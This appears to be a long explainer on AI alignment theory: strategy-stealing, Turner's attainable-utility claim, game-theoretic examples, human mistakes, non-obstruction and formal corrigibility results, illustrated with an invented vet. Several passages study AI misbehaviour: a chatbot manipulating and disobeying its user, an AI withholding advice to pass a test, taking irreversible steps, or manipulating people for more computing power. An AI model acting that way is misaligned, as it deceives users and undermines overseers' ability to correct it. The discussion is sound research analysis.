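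The vet has much less to fear from this kind of competition. Nobody in her county can burn down a farm to reach the next one sooner, because the police and the neighbours would stop them. The closest equivalent is a version of her who wants money for its own sake. If that version invests £10,000 at 7% and leaves it alone, she has about £150,000 after forty years. A version who spends enough on railways each year to cut the growth to 5% has about £70,000, plus the track she has bought. But if the second version is patient, she can also leave the money invested for forty years and then spend all £150,000 on track.

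## When the contest has no fixed total

In Taylor's proof about majorities, copying gives each of the coalition's three groups the same expected share as their opponents, whatever the shares add up to. The next step, concluding that each group gets a quarter, requires a fixed total. Without one, all four groups could get equal but very small shares.

Suppose that each group can either farm or raid. Every group that raids destroys a fifth of the total, and a lone raider also takes half of what remains. If one group raids while the coalition's three groups farm, 0.8 of the total survives, and the raider and the coalition get 0.4 each. If the coalition copies the raider, only 0.2 survives, and the coalition gets three quarters of that, or 0.15. Copying keeps each group in the coalition level with the raider, but the coalition gets more by farming despite the raids.

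### Wei Dai's button game

Wei Dai was puzzled that AI safety researchers took strategy-stealing so seriously, since the world is obviously not zero-sum. He devised a small game in which strategy-stealing fails even for players who care only about outcomes.

Players A and B are in a contest that at most one of them can win. Each gets 3 for winning, and both get 0 if both lose. If A wins, B gets 0, but if B wins, A gets 2 because A is partly altruistic. The payoffs add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. Rescaling the payoffs can't make these totals equal, because both players prefer a win for B to both losing, and in a game with a fixed total no outcome is better than another for both players.

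A moves first and has three options. Pressing a button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the win. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If B passes too, each player has a 50% chance of winning.

To solve the game, we start with B's decision. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B would press. A can foresee this. The table shows what each option is then worth to Wei Dai's altruistic A and to a purely selfish A, who gets nothing if B wins. We added the selfish version to his game.

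| A's first move | What follows | Value to altruistic A | Value to selfish A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins 60% of the time, otherwise both lose | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses and wins 60% of the time, otherwise both lose | 1.2 | 0 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2.0 | 0 |

The altruist surrenders, so B wins without anyone pressing the button. Wei Dai pointed out that no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other, so better negotiation would not help A. If both players could promise to pass, A would expect 2.5, but B would expect only 1.5 and would have no reason to give up a certain 3.

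A never wins, even if B moves first. In that case, A would respond to a pass by passing, which is worth 2.5 to A. B then expects 1.5 from passing and 1.8 from pressing, so B presses. Both players do worse than when A moves first.

Turner's claim compares A with the same person holding a different goal. The selfish A presses and wins 60% of the time, while the altruistic A never wins. If influence means the chance of winning, the altruistic A has lost all of it, so e, the derivation's term for the share of influence lost, is 1. But the altruistic A does slightly better by their own goal than the selfish A does by theirs. On a scale from each goal's worst outcome (0) to its best (1), the altruistic A attains 2/3, or 0.67, and the selfish A attains 1.8/3, or 0.60.

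The same holds for other degrees of altruism. Let w be the value A places on a win for B, anywhere from 0 to 3. A can always press and get 1.8, or surrender and get w, so A's attainable utility is the larger of the two. It stays at 0.60 of the maximum until w reaches 1.8, then rises to 1 as w reaches 3. A gives up influence only when that serves A's goal better than keeping it.

Specialisation counts only what a person's efforts add, which makes altruism look less favourable. If A does nothing, B presses, and an altruistic A still gets 1.2 out of 3. A's efforts therefore add 0.27 for the altruistic goal and 0.60 for the selfish one. Over all values of w, the most that A's efforts add is 2.5 times the least, which is half the cut-off for overwhelming specialisation. The game shows that influence can depend heavily on a person's goal, but it doesn't produce the kind of spike that Turner's claim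 rules out.

### Threats that only some goals make credible

Christiano's example of a threat is more damaging to Turner's claim. If 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, the 1% may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. Christiano thought the majority could not copy this strategy. He had no strong view on how serious the problem was, though he could imagine it being a big deal.

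If the majority gives in, its share falls from 0.99 to 0.50. If it refuses, it keeps 0.99 unless the minority carries out the threat. Giving in is therefore better if the majority thinks the chance of the minority doing so is above about 49.5%. The majority could make the same threat, but it would risk 99% of the world to gain 1%.

The minority's threat may not be credible either. If its goals are met steadily better as it gets more resources, it would lose the 1% it already has by destroying the world. The threat would be more credible if the minority had an all-or-nothing goal that required half of the world's resources. Its 1% would then be worthless to it, so it would lose nothing by carrying out the threat.

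This makes the goal a source of bargaining power. Suppose one person controls 1% of the world's resources and could destroy the rest. With a goal proportional to resources, they score 0.01. With the all-or-nothing goal, a successful threat raises their score from 0 to 1. If most of the goals on their list are proportional, their specialisation is about 100.

Unlike the altruist in the button game, the majority gets nothing in return for the influence it gives up, because it doesn't value what the minority will do with that influence. The cases also differ because B would press the button whether A was selfish or altruistic, while someone facing a threat responds to what the threatener wants, since that shows whether they would carry it out.

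Few people can threaten the world, but smaller threats are common. In an invented example, the vet and her brother inherit a farm worth £400,000, and a court case would cost them all of it. If she wants to buy railway track, each extra pound helps, and suing would lose her the £200,000 she would get from an equal division, so her brother can safely refuse to give her more than half. But if she wants only a particular locomotive that costs £300,000, and a smaller sum is no use to her, she loses nothing by suing instead of accepting half. If her brother believes this, he is better off accepting £100,000 than getting nothing.

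The locomotive gives her one and a half times as much money from the inheritance as the track would. The effect on her total influence is smaller, because she gets most of her money from work, not from dividing up property under threat. Courts also limit how much damage she can do. A threat could produce a very large spike for someone who can destroy things worth far more than they own, but there is little reason to expect one in an ordinary life.

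### Recklessness and small groups

Some people can pursue dangerous plans because they don't mind the danger. Christiano's examples included technologies that might cause extinction and commitments that help in bargaining but risk sacrificing part of the universe. He didn't consider accidental extinction a big part of the problem, because it seemed much easier to cause extinction deliberately. Wei Dai replied that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and might build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

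Lukas Finnveden noticed a related problem. Avoiding extinction benefits everybody, but a small group has less reason to contribute to it and gains just as much from other people's efforts. For example, suppose a plan adds half a percentage point to a group's share of the world's resources, but carries a 1% risk of destroying everything. A group that starts with 1% would have an expected share of 1.5% × 0.99, or about 1.49%, so the plan is worthwhile. A group that starts with 99% would have an expected share of 99.5% × 0.99, or about 98.5%, so it should refuse.

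This advantage is a problem for the claim that a majority can match a minority's plans, but it doesn't make the vet specialised. Whether she wants cows or railways, she is a very small party with the same opportunity to benefit from other people's caution. Her goal matters only if it changes how much she minds the danger. If she cared only about railways, she could accept a risk to the county that she would refuse if she cared about its children.

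Even then, the cautious version has the same plans available. She refuses the dangerous one because it would be worse by her own goal, much as the altruist in the button game surrenders because winning is not worth the risk. The reckless version may end up with more money, but that doesn't translate directly into more attainable utility. The cautious version's score falls when other people are reckless and she has to live with the results. Their behaviour may threaten nearly all of her goals, although goals that need the world to survive for a long time will suffer most.

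### Racing for a second galaxy

Waste can also reduce the total without favouring any goal. The economist Robin Hanson explored this in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a paper on how competing colonists might burn up much of space in their hurry to settle it. Wei Dai illustrated the idea with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. A spends an amount c_A of the first galaxy on colonisation, and B spends c_B. Each keeps what they don't spend and wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to their spending. A's payoff is

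U_A = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B).

A should keep spending until one more unit of resources wins only one more unit of the second galaxy. At that point the derivative of A's payoff is zero, which gives c_B / (c_A + c_B)² = 1. Both players are in the same position, so they spend the same amount, c. The condition becomes 1/(4c) = 1, so c = 0.25. Each player burns half of what they own, keeps 0.25 and wins 0.50 of the second galaxy, ending with 0.75.

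The players would have 1 each if they agreed to split the second galaxy without a race. But if B spent only 0.04, A would do best to spend 0.16, winning four fifths of the second galaxy and ending with 1.14. Unless they can enforce an agreement, each has a reason to spend more.

The waste grows with the number of competitors. If ten players each own a tenth of the first galaxy, then by the same calculation each spends 0.09. Together they use up 90% of that galaxy to win another of the same size, and each ends with 0.11 instead of the 0.20 they could have had.

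However, neither calculation depends on what the players want the resources for. A player who switched from wanting paperclips to wanting happy people would spend the same amount and still have a payoff of 0.75. The contest has no fixed total, but strategy-stealing still gives each player an equal share of what remains. This kind of waste lowers the payoff for every goal without favouring any particular one.

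The result changes if one player, like Carlsmith's locusts, doesn't mind burning the first galaxy. This is another addition to Wei Dai's model. Suppose that A cares only about winning the second galaxy and spends all of its 0.5 of the first. B's best response is to spend about 0.21, which leaves A with 71% of the second galaxy and B with 29%. B also keeps 0.29 of the first galaxy, so its total falls from 0.75 to 0.59.

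If A returned to an ordinary goal, A's share of the second galaxy would drop from 71% to 50%. That makes e about 0.3, a substantial advantage but far from enough to take A past the cut-off by itself.

### Whether long-run resources are fixed

Wei Dai presented his games during an online discussion in which others defended strategy-stealing as a rough guide. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that if people had almost completely solved AI alignment, the situation would be close to a unit-sum game for those who care mainly about the long run. Their goals depend mostly on long-run resources, and the total of those resources is nearly fixed.

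He allowed for a few exceptions, including *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light. Greenblatt had written in a comment on Carlsmith's talk that vacuum decay could destroy about as much value as locusts if nobody took serious precautions.

Wei Dai gave three reasons to doubt that the total is fixed. Colonists might burn resources in a race. Wars might destroy large parts of space, and even the possibility of war gives an advantage to whoever can threaten mutual destruction. Finally, some resources may be worth more when combined. A future civilisation might use black holes to get rid of waste from computing, and a black hole's capacity to absorb disorder rises with the square of its mass. If two parties each held half of the available mass, each would have a quarter of the maximum capacity, so half of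 that maximum would go unused unless they pooled their mass.

Greenblatt thought a wasteful race was possible but unlikely. He expected negotiation to be fairly easy because few parties would have strongly locust-like values. Even without negotiation, he thought colonists would burn only a small fraction of their resources, since that would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed. He said he hadn't looked into this seriously because nothing he cared about seemed to depend on it.

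Wei Dai replied that easy negotiation does not restore the fixed total. In the button game, the players reach an efficient outcome without anyone taking a dangerous action, but the altruist is still at a disadvantage because B's threat to press the button is credible. This objection is correct against strategy-stealing but weaker against Turner's claim, because the altruist's disadvantage in influence didn't lower their attainable utility below the selfish player's.

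The participants also disagreed about the physics. Wei Dai answered Greenblatt with a language model's written argument that the energy needed to accelerate a probe rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light. Another participant objected that the argument included no useful numbers, and that beyond some point a faster probe gains almost nothing.

The numbers support part of that objection. A probe needs about 3.5 times as much energy to travel at 99.9% of the speed of light as at 99%, and on a journey of a million light years it arrives about 9,000 years sooner. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% more than triples the energy needed and saves only about another 900 years. Even 900 years could matter if the first to arrive takes everything, but colonists also need time to gather the extra energy. The participant argued that most of the universe's energy lies between the starting point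 and the universe's far edge, and that by the time colonists had stopped to collect it, the leading probes would be far ahead.

Wei Dai accepted that his answer did not settle the matter. He suggested that if extra speed stopped being useful, colonists could spend the energy on more ships, including warships. He also questioned whether anyone could launch directly across the universe. If colonists could reach only about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, those who settled along the way would keep finding new targets to compete for.

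Wei Dai had raised a different doubt many years earlier. In March 1998, Hanson had told him that regions of space would have to expand as fast as possible to avoid falling behind their neighbours. Dai asked, in a message headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, whether that pressure would apply only at the borders, so that each region might concentrate its resources there and leave its interior relatively untouched.

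Nobody in the discussion established how much a race would waste. One participant defended strategy-stealing on different grounds: people who use it usually want to find specific reasons why it fails and estimate how much each matters. By that participant's count, only two of Christiano's eleven failures come from the lack of a fixed total. For Turner's claim, the amount of waste matters less than whether it falls more heavily on some goals. The cosmic argument has little bearing on what the vet can do in twenty years.

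### A theorem about players with goals

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos and Turner studied games whose players have goals, unlike the players in Taylor's. Each player receives a random goal, and everyone knows the probabilities. The players then act at the same time, and each gets a reward that depends on their own goal and everyone's actions.

A strategy profile, σ, specifies how every player would act for each goal they might receive. The POWER of player i is

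POWER(i, σ) is the average, over player i's possible goals, of the highest expected reward i could get from any action if the others follow σ.

This is the average height of the player's attainable-utility landscape, assuming the player finds the best action for every goal. Turner first thought of power as the ability to achieve one's goals even when everyone else tries their best to prevent it. The final definition instead takes the other players' actual strategies as fixed.

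The theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number, c, for every combination of goals and actions. For n players, Stavrianos proved that

POWER(1, σ) + … + POWER(n, σ) ≥ c,

with equality exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is already doing as well as they can for each goal they might have, given what the others are doing.

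1. A player's best available action is worth at least as much as what they do under σ. Their POWER is therefore at least as high as the reward they actually expect.
2. The rewards the players actually expect add up to c, because the game is constant-sum.
3. The players' POWER therefore adds up to at least c. It adds up to exactly c only if nobody could improve on what they are already doing.

In chess, for example, the sum can exceed c. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as a win for Black, then c is 0. If two beginners play badly enough, either could win by replying perfectly to the other's actual strategy. Each then has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2, even though they can't both win.

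Some readers found this result obvious, but another thought it odd that total power is greater when everyone plays badly. Turner had at first expected the sum always to be constant, and the theorem led him to think his intuition had been mistaken. As players improve, they have fewer opportunities to exploit one another, so total power falls. Stavrianos connected this with the idea that agents may start fighting over resources only once they are advanced enough.

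The theorem limits the players' total POWER but not how unevenly one player's ability is spread across goals. Suppose A has five equally likely goals and B has one. Whatever either player does, A's rewards follow the earlier spiky landscape, and B gets 1 minus A's reward. A's POWER is then 0.26 and B's is 0.74. Neither figure would change if A's landscape were flat at 0.26, and both games satisfy the theorem with c equal to 1.

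Stavrianos also considered the opposite extreme, in which all players receive identical rewards. He suspected that each player's POWER would then be as high as if everyone else did exactly what that player wanted. This needs a further condition, because people who share a goal may not find the best way to pursue it. Suppose two friends each get 10 if they meet at the station, 5 if they meet at the café and 0 if they miss each other. If both are heading for the café, neither can do better by going to the station alone, so each has a POWER of 5 instead of 10.

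The constant-sum condition also excludes gains from trade, such as those from exchanging the surgeon's operations for building work. If all rewards had to add up to a constant, an exchange that helped both sides would have to hurt somebody else by the same amount. It is easier to argue that the surgeon can keep her share of influence when her goal changes if total influence is fixed, but she needs gains from trade to turn that share into a house.

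## People's mistakes, and judging an AI against what people could do alone

The derivation assumed that the vet makes no serious mistakes, whatever her goal. Joe Collman's main objection in 2021 was that people do make serious mistakes, and that these harm some goals more than others. He expected people to become very good at steering the world, but thought they might still choose the wrong goal or fail to achieve the one they chose. A person could have the same money, allies and knowledge for every goal, with good strategies available for each, and still have a spiky landscape. Collman doubted that strategy-stealing mattered much if people could fail this badly.

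### How a mistake makes a spike

In Collman's example, people accidentally release a powerful AI that irreversibly turns the world into a utopia for lovers of 1980s hairstyles. The outcome is the same whatever people wanted. Anyone who wanted exactly this outcome does extremely well, so the landscape has a spike at that goal, although nobody aimed for it.

Turner found this odd because, as Collman had drawn it, civilisation would build the same AI whatever its values were. Civilisations would have to be careful enough to avoid outright catastrophe, yet always make the mistake that led to the hairstyles. Collman replied that the mistake didn't need to happen for every goal. He thought many narrow spikes were more likely, each caused by a mistake that affects a small group of similar goals.

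He also described a more ordinary way for this to happen. People write down what they want and leave out something that matters somewhat to almost every goal they might turn out to have, but not at all to one of them. They then pursue the written version as hard as they can and sacrifice the missing thing, which serves that one goal best. Later they discover that their actual goal was one of the others.

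Suppose the vet raises money to build a village beside her restored railway. She plans for housing, low rents and jobs, but forgets about noise. All five goals on her list include what she planned for, but four of them also give peace and quiet 30% of the weight. If the village turns out perfectly except for lorries passing all night, it scores 100% on the fifth goal and 70% on each of the others. Her best score is only 1.4 times her median, far below the cut-off of 5. For an omission to reach the cut-off by itself, the missing thing would need 80% of the weight in the typical goal, and few people overlook that much of what they want. The hairstyle AI's spike is much bigger because most other goals score almost nothing.

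Collman's other example was a software bug. Turner had pointed out that an AI could help people with a goal P and people with the opposite goal, −P, by giving them a lot of money and shutting itself off. Collman imagined someone pursuing −P who relies on software with a hidden error that drops minus signs. That person would end up using the money to advance P, which would set back their own goal.

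For instance, two campaigners use the same planning software, one to get more trains through a village and the other to get fewer. The second asks it for a change of −10 trains a day, but the software reads this as 10, and her well-funded campaign adds ten trains. Without the money, it would have added only two. She fails because she copied her rival's strategy exactly, including the software.

Turner agreed that people can undermine their own goals, but he had never said that money helps everyone in every case. Collman accepted that the bug didn't address Turner's main point. The bug also ruins one goal and leaves the others alone, so it makes a hole in the landscape rather than a spike. Mistakes make a person much more specialised only if they badly damage the typical goal and mostly spare the best one.

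The bound can take account of this. Let m be the extra fraction of attainable utility that mistakes cost the typical goal, compared with the best one. The bound becomes

1 / ((1 − e)(1 − d)(1 − m)).

With e at 0.2 and d at 0.3, as before, it reaches 5 when m is about 0.64. The vet could lose more than half of what she might have achieved for a typical goal, make no mistakes with cows, and stay below the cut-off.

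Her mistakes probably follow this pattern to some extent. She would notice a wrong dose for a calf at once, but she might sign a contract for the wrong kind of rail. However, she can pay an engineer to read the contract, and if she loses a year's savings she can start again. The people in Collman's example can't start again, because a powerful AI has made their first mistake permanent. His objection is therefore much stronger for humanity as a whole than for one person with ordinary means.

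### Whether mistakes could even out

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, agreed that people might pursue the wrong goals, but saw no reason to expect them to do better at some goals than others. If all the goals in the set were about equally hard to specify, people might miss each by about the same amount, and the landscape would be flat after all.

Collman thought this was possible but very unlikely. People might aim for A, hit B, and get 70% of what they could have had for A. They might aim for B, hit C, and get 70% again, and so on through the whole list. But he saw no reason to expect every miss to be the same size or do the same damage.

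He is right that it would be a remarkable coincidence if mistakes set a person back equally at every goal, but Turner's claim can hold without that. Suppose a person could have done equally well at every goal, and mistakes leave them with between 30% and 100% of that, spread evenly over the list. The median goal keeps 65%, so the ratio of the best goal to the median is only about 1.5. Mistakes alone would raise the ratio to 5 only if the median goal kept no more than a fifth as much as the best one.

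### How good to assume people are

Collman's objection leads to a dilemma about pol, the rule that gives the plan a person would follow for each goal. If pol gives a good plan for every goal, the landscape may well be flat, but pol no longer describes real people, who sometimes follow bad plans. Once pol allows for those bad plans, the landscape may be full of spikes.

The first option, assuming that people make no mistakes, is dangerous when someone uses the landscape to judge an AI. Suppose the vet has a 50% chance of reopening her line without help. An AI reorganises her charity so that she has a 90% chance if she runs it flawlessly, but one wrong decision will bankrupt it. In practice, she has a 40% chance of avoiding that decision, so her real chance falls to 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. An assessor who assumes that she makes no mistakes will conclude that the AI raised her chance from 50% to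 90%. Collman worried that an AI judged this way could put people in positions where one mistake would be disastrous, then blame them for making it.

Turner's definition doesn't require this assumption, since his pol reflects people's actual abilities, and he had explained why it should. If people were superintelligent, switching on a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might hardly lower their attainable utility, because they could cope with it. Overestimating people's abilities therefore leads to underestimating the harm an AI can do to them.

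Collman thought the remaining option, the second, was the only realistic one, because if people could be relied on to pursue their goals well, there would be no AI alignment problem to solve. Turner answered that in the real world pol is "pretty reasonable for the relevant goals". This is a much weaker standard than reliability, and with a cut-off of 5 it may be enough for the vet. Neither offered evidence about how large people's mistakes are for different goals.

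One commenter suggested solving this by having people tell the AI that their goals are not on a spike. Collman replied that this would be a claim about their competence. In effect, they would be saying that they had no blind spots and never mistook one target for another. If that were false, the AI would make plans that assumed they were more capable than they are.

The same difficulty affects the AI that Heitzig and Potham designed to look after human power. Its model of human behaviour allows for people's limited rationality and their reactions to the AI's earlier actions, but the designers have to supply that model. If the model treats people as more capable than they are, the AI will overestimate how much power they have.

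### A good offer that fails the test

Non-obstruction requires that switching an AI on leaves people no less able to reach any goal in a set. Even a moderately uneven baseline can cause problems under this requirement. In Collman's example, people can't yet tell two goals, P and Q, apart. They have the same plan for both, and it happens to suit Q much better.

In the vet's case, Q could be a railway that delights visitors and P a railway that gets villagers to work. She has always thought of them as one goal. Her plan to run steam trains on Sundays scores 1.00 for Q and 0.40 for P. An AI could point out the difference and suggest a slightly plainer line that also carries weekday trains, which would score 0.99 for Q and 0.90 for P. Since she doesn't know which goal she really has, she would be wise to accept.

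But telling her would make the AI fail the strict test, because her score for Q would fall from 1.00 to 0.99. An AI built to pass that test would have a reason to keep quiet and let her carry on with the worse plan. Collman also worried that the AI might take irreversible steps to protect the best score because people would later want to give it up.

After talking to Turner, Collman added a possible remedy, which Turner had suggested and both accepted. The AI would have to preserve only about 98% of baseline attainable utility for each goal. The suggestion to the vet then passes, since 0.99 is above 0.98. Collman thought the margin would also leave room for long reflection, because humanity might lose something by thinking for a few thousand years before acting, but probably not 2% of what it could ever achieve.

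Each row of the table gives a different offer. The last column shows how confident the vet would have to be that her goal is Q for refusing to make sense.

| Score for Q | Score for P | Average (baseline 0.70) | Strict test | 98% margin | Refuse only if the chance of Q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Passes | Passes | Never refuse |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.945 | Fails | Passes | 98% |
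| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | Fails | Fails | 95% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Fails | Fails | 83% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Fails | Fails | 58% |

The margin doesn't help once the score for Q drops below 0.98, however much the score for P rises. The third offer fails even though it has the highest average in the table. Someone who thought P and Q equally likely should accept all five offers.

The margin also makes the least difference where the baseline is most uneven. Suppose an AI raises the scores on every goal to the same level. In the nearly flat landscape used earlier, where the best score was 4% above the median, the margin cuts the gain needed at the median goal from 4% to 2%. If the best score is five times the median, the margin means the AI has to multiply the median score by 4.9 instead of 5.

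A wider margin would let through more good offers but also harmful AI systems. In the earlier example with a baseline of 170, 10, 10 and 10, the AI that brings every goal to 100 would need a margin of 41%. At that margin, an AI that took away 40% of people's ability at every goal would also pass. Collman would have liked a formula for the margin that a given set of goals requires. He didn't mind whether the answer was 0.01% or 0.001%, but thought that an answer like 80% would mean something strange was going on.

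He also considered having the AI maximise the sum of people's attainable utility over all the goals. This would allow every offer in the table, but he later decided that it missed the point, because the result looked nothing like an AI that lets people correct it. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power also adds over goals, but squares each score first. Before they take the logarithm, the vet's baseline is worth 1.16 and the offer of 0.99 and 0.90 is worth 1.79, a clear improvement. The offer of 0.75 and 0.75 is worth only 1.13, so by this measure she would lose power if she accepted it, although her average score would rise.

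### Which world to compare with

All of this depends on what people could do without the AI, which Turner and Collman imagined differently. Collman compared switching the AI on with leaving only that AI off, so other people might still build powerful AI systems or find another way to pursue a narrow goal with great force.

Turner thought the more serious objection to his baseline was that people might decide against the first AI and then switch on a second one that destroys the world whatever their goals are. The first AI could then do enormous damage and still look no worse than the alternative. He called that a silly baseline for conceptual analysis and suggested comparing the AI with an ordinary state of affairs, such as the early twenty-first century.

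The choice can reverse a verdict, as the invented scores in this table show.

| World | Attainable utility for four goals |
|---|---|
| Early twenty-first century | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| This AI off, but a rival AI on | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Weak helper on, beside the rival | 0.90, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Strong helper on, replacing the rival | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |

The weak helper passes and the strong helper fails when the baseline is the rival's world, because the strong helper reduces the first score from 0.90 to 0.60. The results are reversed when the baseline is the early twenty-first century.

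Turner's fixed baseline also catches harm that builds up slowly. He imagined people switching on a series of AIs that maximise advertisement clicks, each making it slightly harder for people to do anything else. If each AI had to match only the world just before it, the 98% margin would not stop this, and after 35 AIs people could have less than half their original ability.

Collman objected that the alternative is hard to define. Leaving one system off is simple to define, even if its effects are hard to calculate. A world in which nobody ever pursues any of these goals powerfully is much less clear, because people might become powerful optimisers through biological enhancement and closer connections with one another. Turner's early twenty-first century avoids part of this difficulty because it is a real period, but someone still has to specify how far people in it may develop.

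Collman saw a further problem if the AI had to pass the test again later. Suppose an AI, X, compares itself with a world that has no powerful optimisers, and lets someone build Y, which serves a few goals extremely well and irreversibly locks in its results. Switching X off would then leave the spike for those few goals in place. To pass the test at that point, X has to protect the spike or shut down, even if it could have reversed what Y did. Collman concluded that anyone who wants an AI to beat a moderate, flat baseline should simply ask for that.

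He had earlier suggested another baseline, what people could do with the AI off if they knew everything it knows. This would remove the AI's reason for hiding the difference between P and Q from the vet. But he came to think it fails for much the same reason as telling the AI that people have no blind spots: people with the AI off would not have its knowledge.

### A way of thinking about corrigibility

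Turner replied to many of these cases that non-obstruction only explains why people value *corrigibility*, which he defined as an AI letting people correct it without manipulating them. He compared non-obstruction to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but are not a plan for going to the moon. He added that people who pursue their goals badly enough will get bad results from a corrigible AI too, so their mistakes are no special reason to reject non-obstruction.

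This answers the worry that an AI would hide information to pass the test, since Turner never proposed giving an AI the test. It doesn't fully answer the example of P and Q. An AI that offers the vet 0.99 and 0.90 does what most people would want from a helpful adviser, yet the strict definition still counts it as obstructive. That is a flaw in the definition even if nobody builds anything from it.

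### What Carey and Everitt proved

Carey and Everitt formalised these ideas for one kind of correction, shutting the AI down. In their model, the AI acts, the person either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the AI then decides how to respond. They define three properties.

- *Obedience* means that the AI is certain to shut down if the person asks.
- *Vigilance* means that the person asks whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue would leave them worse off on average than shutting it down.
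- *Caution* means that shutting the AI down would not leave the person below a neutral level on average.

An AI with all three properties provably leaves the person at or above the neutral level on average. To qualify, it must ensure that the person is vigilant, rather than leave this to chance.

The main result on non-obstruction uses only obedience and vigilance. An AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in the person's goal and behaviour that preserves their vigilance.

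1. Suppose the AI is obedient and the person remains vigilant under a new goal. The person stops the AI whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown, and the AI obeys. It therefore continues only when the person can expect to do at least as well as they would if it shut down.
2. Suppose instead that the AI would sometimes disobey, or would leave the person unable to spot one bad situation. Choose a goal for which that lapse is catastrophic. With that goal, the person does worse than if the AI had shut down, so the AI is obstructive.

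The result partly confirmed a suggestion by the researcher Michael Dennis that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt also showed that it isn't enough for an AI to shut down whenever that would leave the person better off. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then, having worked out what the user really wants, does the opposite of what the user asks. This serves the user's original goal, but if the user's only goal were to be obeyed, the chatbot would score −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

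Collman's objection applies again to vigilance, because the theorem covers only changes that preserve it, and a vet who is vigilant about cows may not be vigilant about railways. Suppose half of an AI's plans would raise her chance of success by 0.4 and the other half would lower it by 0.6. If she stops every bad plan, the AI adds 0.2 on average. If she misses half of the bad plans, it adds only 0.05. If she misses more than two thirds, she would be better off without it. The same obedient AI could therefore help her with cows, where she catches nearly every bad plan, and hinder her with railways.

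Carey and Everitt acknowledged that vigilance is hard to ensure. Its definition refers to what is really good for the person, and designers who knew that could build an AI to pursue it directly, with much less need for instructions. They suggested partial remedies, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or training an AI to explain its plan's consequences. They also noted that vigilance doesn't rule out all manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person might still be right to leave it on.

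Later work has kept the assumption. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do its task. In a one-step model, Nayebi proves that such an AI always waits for the person's decision, even if the person isn't fully rational. But to prove that the person benefits, he again assumes vigilance and caution and relies on Carey and Everitt's result.

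He also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An AI can accept every correction and still do harm, or do good while ignoring its off switch. Turner had given an example of the first kind in 2020, an AI that hurts one random person every day but lets anyone switch it off. A defence of Turner's claim would need a limit on how much more often the vet will make mistakes with one goal than with another, and none of these proofs provides one.

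### How to assess such an argument

This procedure is a reconstruction that puts these points in a usable order. The table applies it to the vet, using invented numbers for an AI that checks her plans and slows her down slightly. Doing nothing scores zero for every goal.

| Goal | Without mistakes, AI off | Share left after mistakes | Real score, AI off | Real score, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
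| Healthier cows | 0.60 | 95% | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| A reopened railway | 0.40 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| A working church organ | 0.40 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| A village opera | 0.40 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| A less lonely village | 0.30 | 40% | 0.12 | 0.27 |

1. Write down whose abilities are in question, how long they have, and which goals count, before estimating any scores.
2. Describe the world with the AI off, including any other AI systems in it. If another reasonable baseline would change the verdict, report both results.
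3. Estimate how well the person would do at each goal without mistakes, and divide the best score by the median. For the vet, this gives 1.5.
4. For each goal, name the most likely serious mistakes and ask whether the person would notice them in time to recover. Reduce the scores accordingly and calculate the ratio again. The vet's rises to about 2.9, so most of her unevenness comes from mistakes and not from a lack of influence.
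5. Estimate the scores with the AI on, assuming the same fallible person. The AI may prevent some of their mistakes and cause others.
6. Compare the two situations goal by goal. The vet keeps only 96% of her score for cows, so the AI fails even with the 98% margin, although it raises every other score by at least half.
7. If the AI fails, work out how sure the person would have to be of the goal that suffers before refusing made sense. If the vet's other four goals are equally likely, she should refuse only if she is more than about 88% sure that she cares most about cows.
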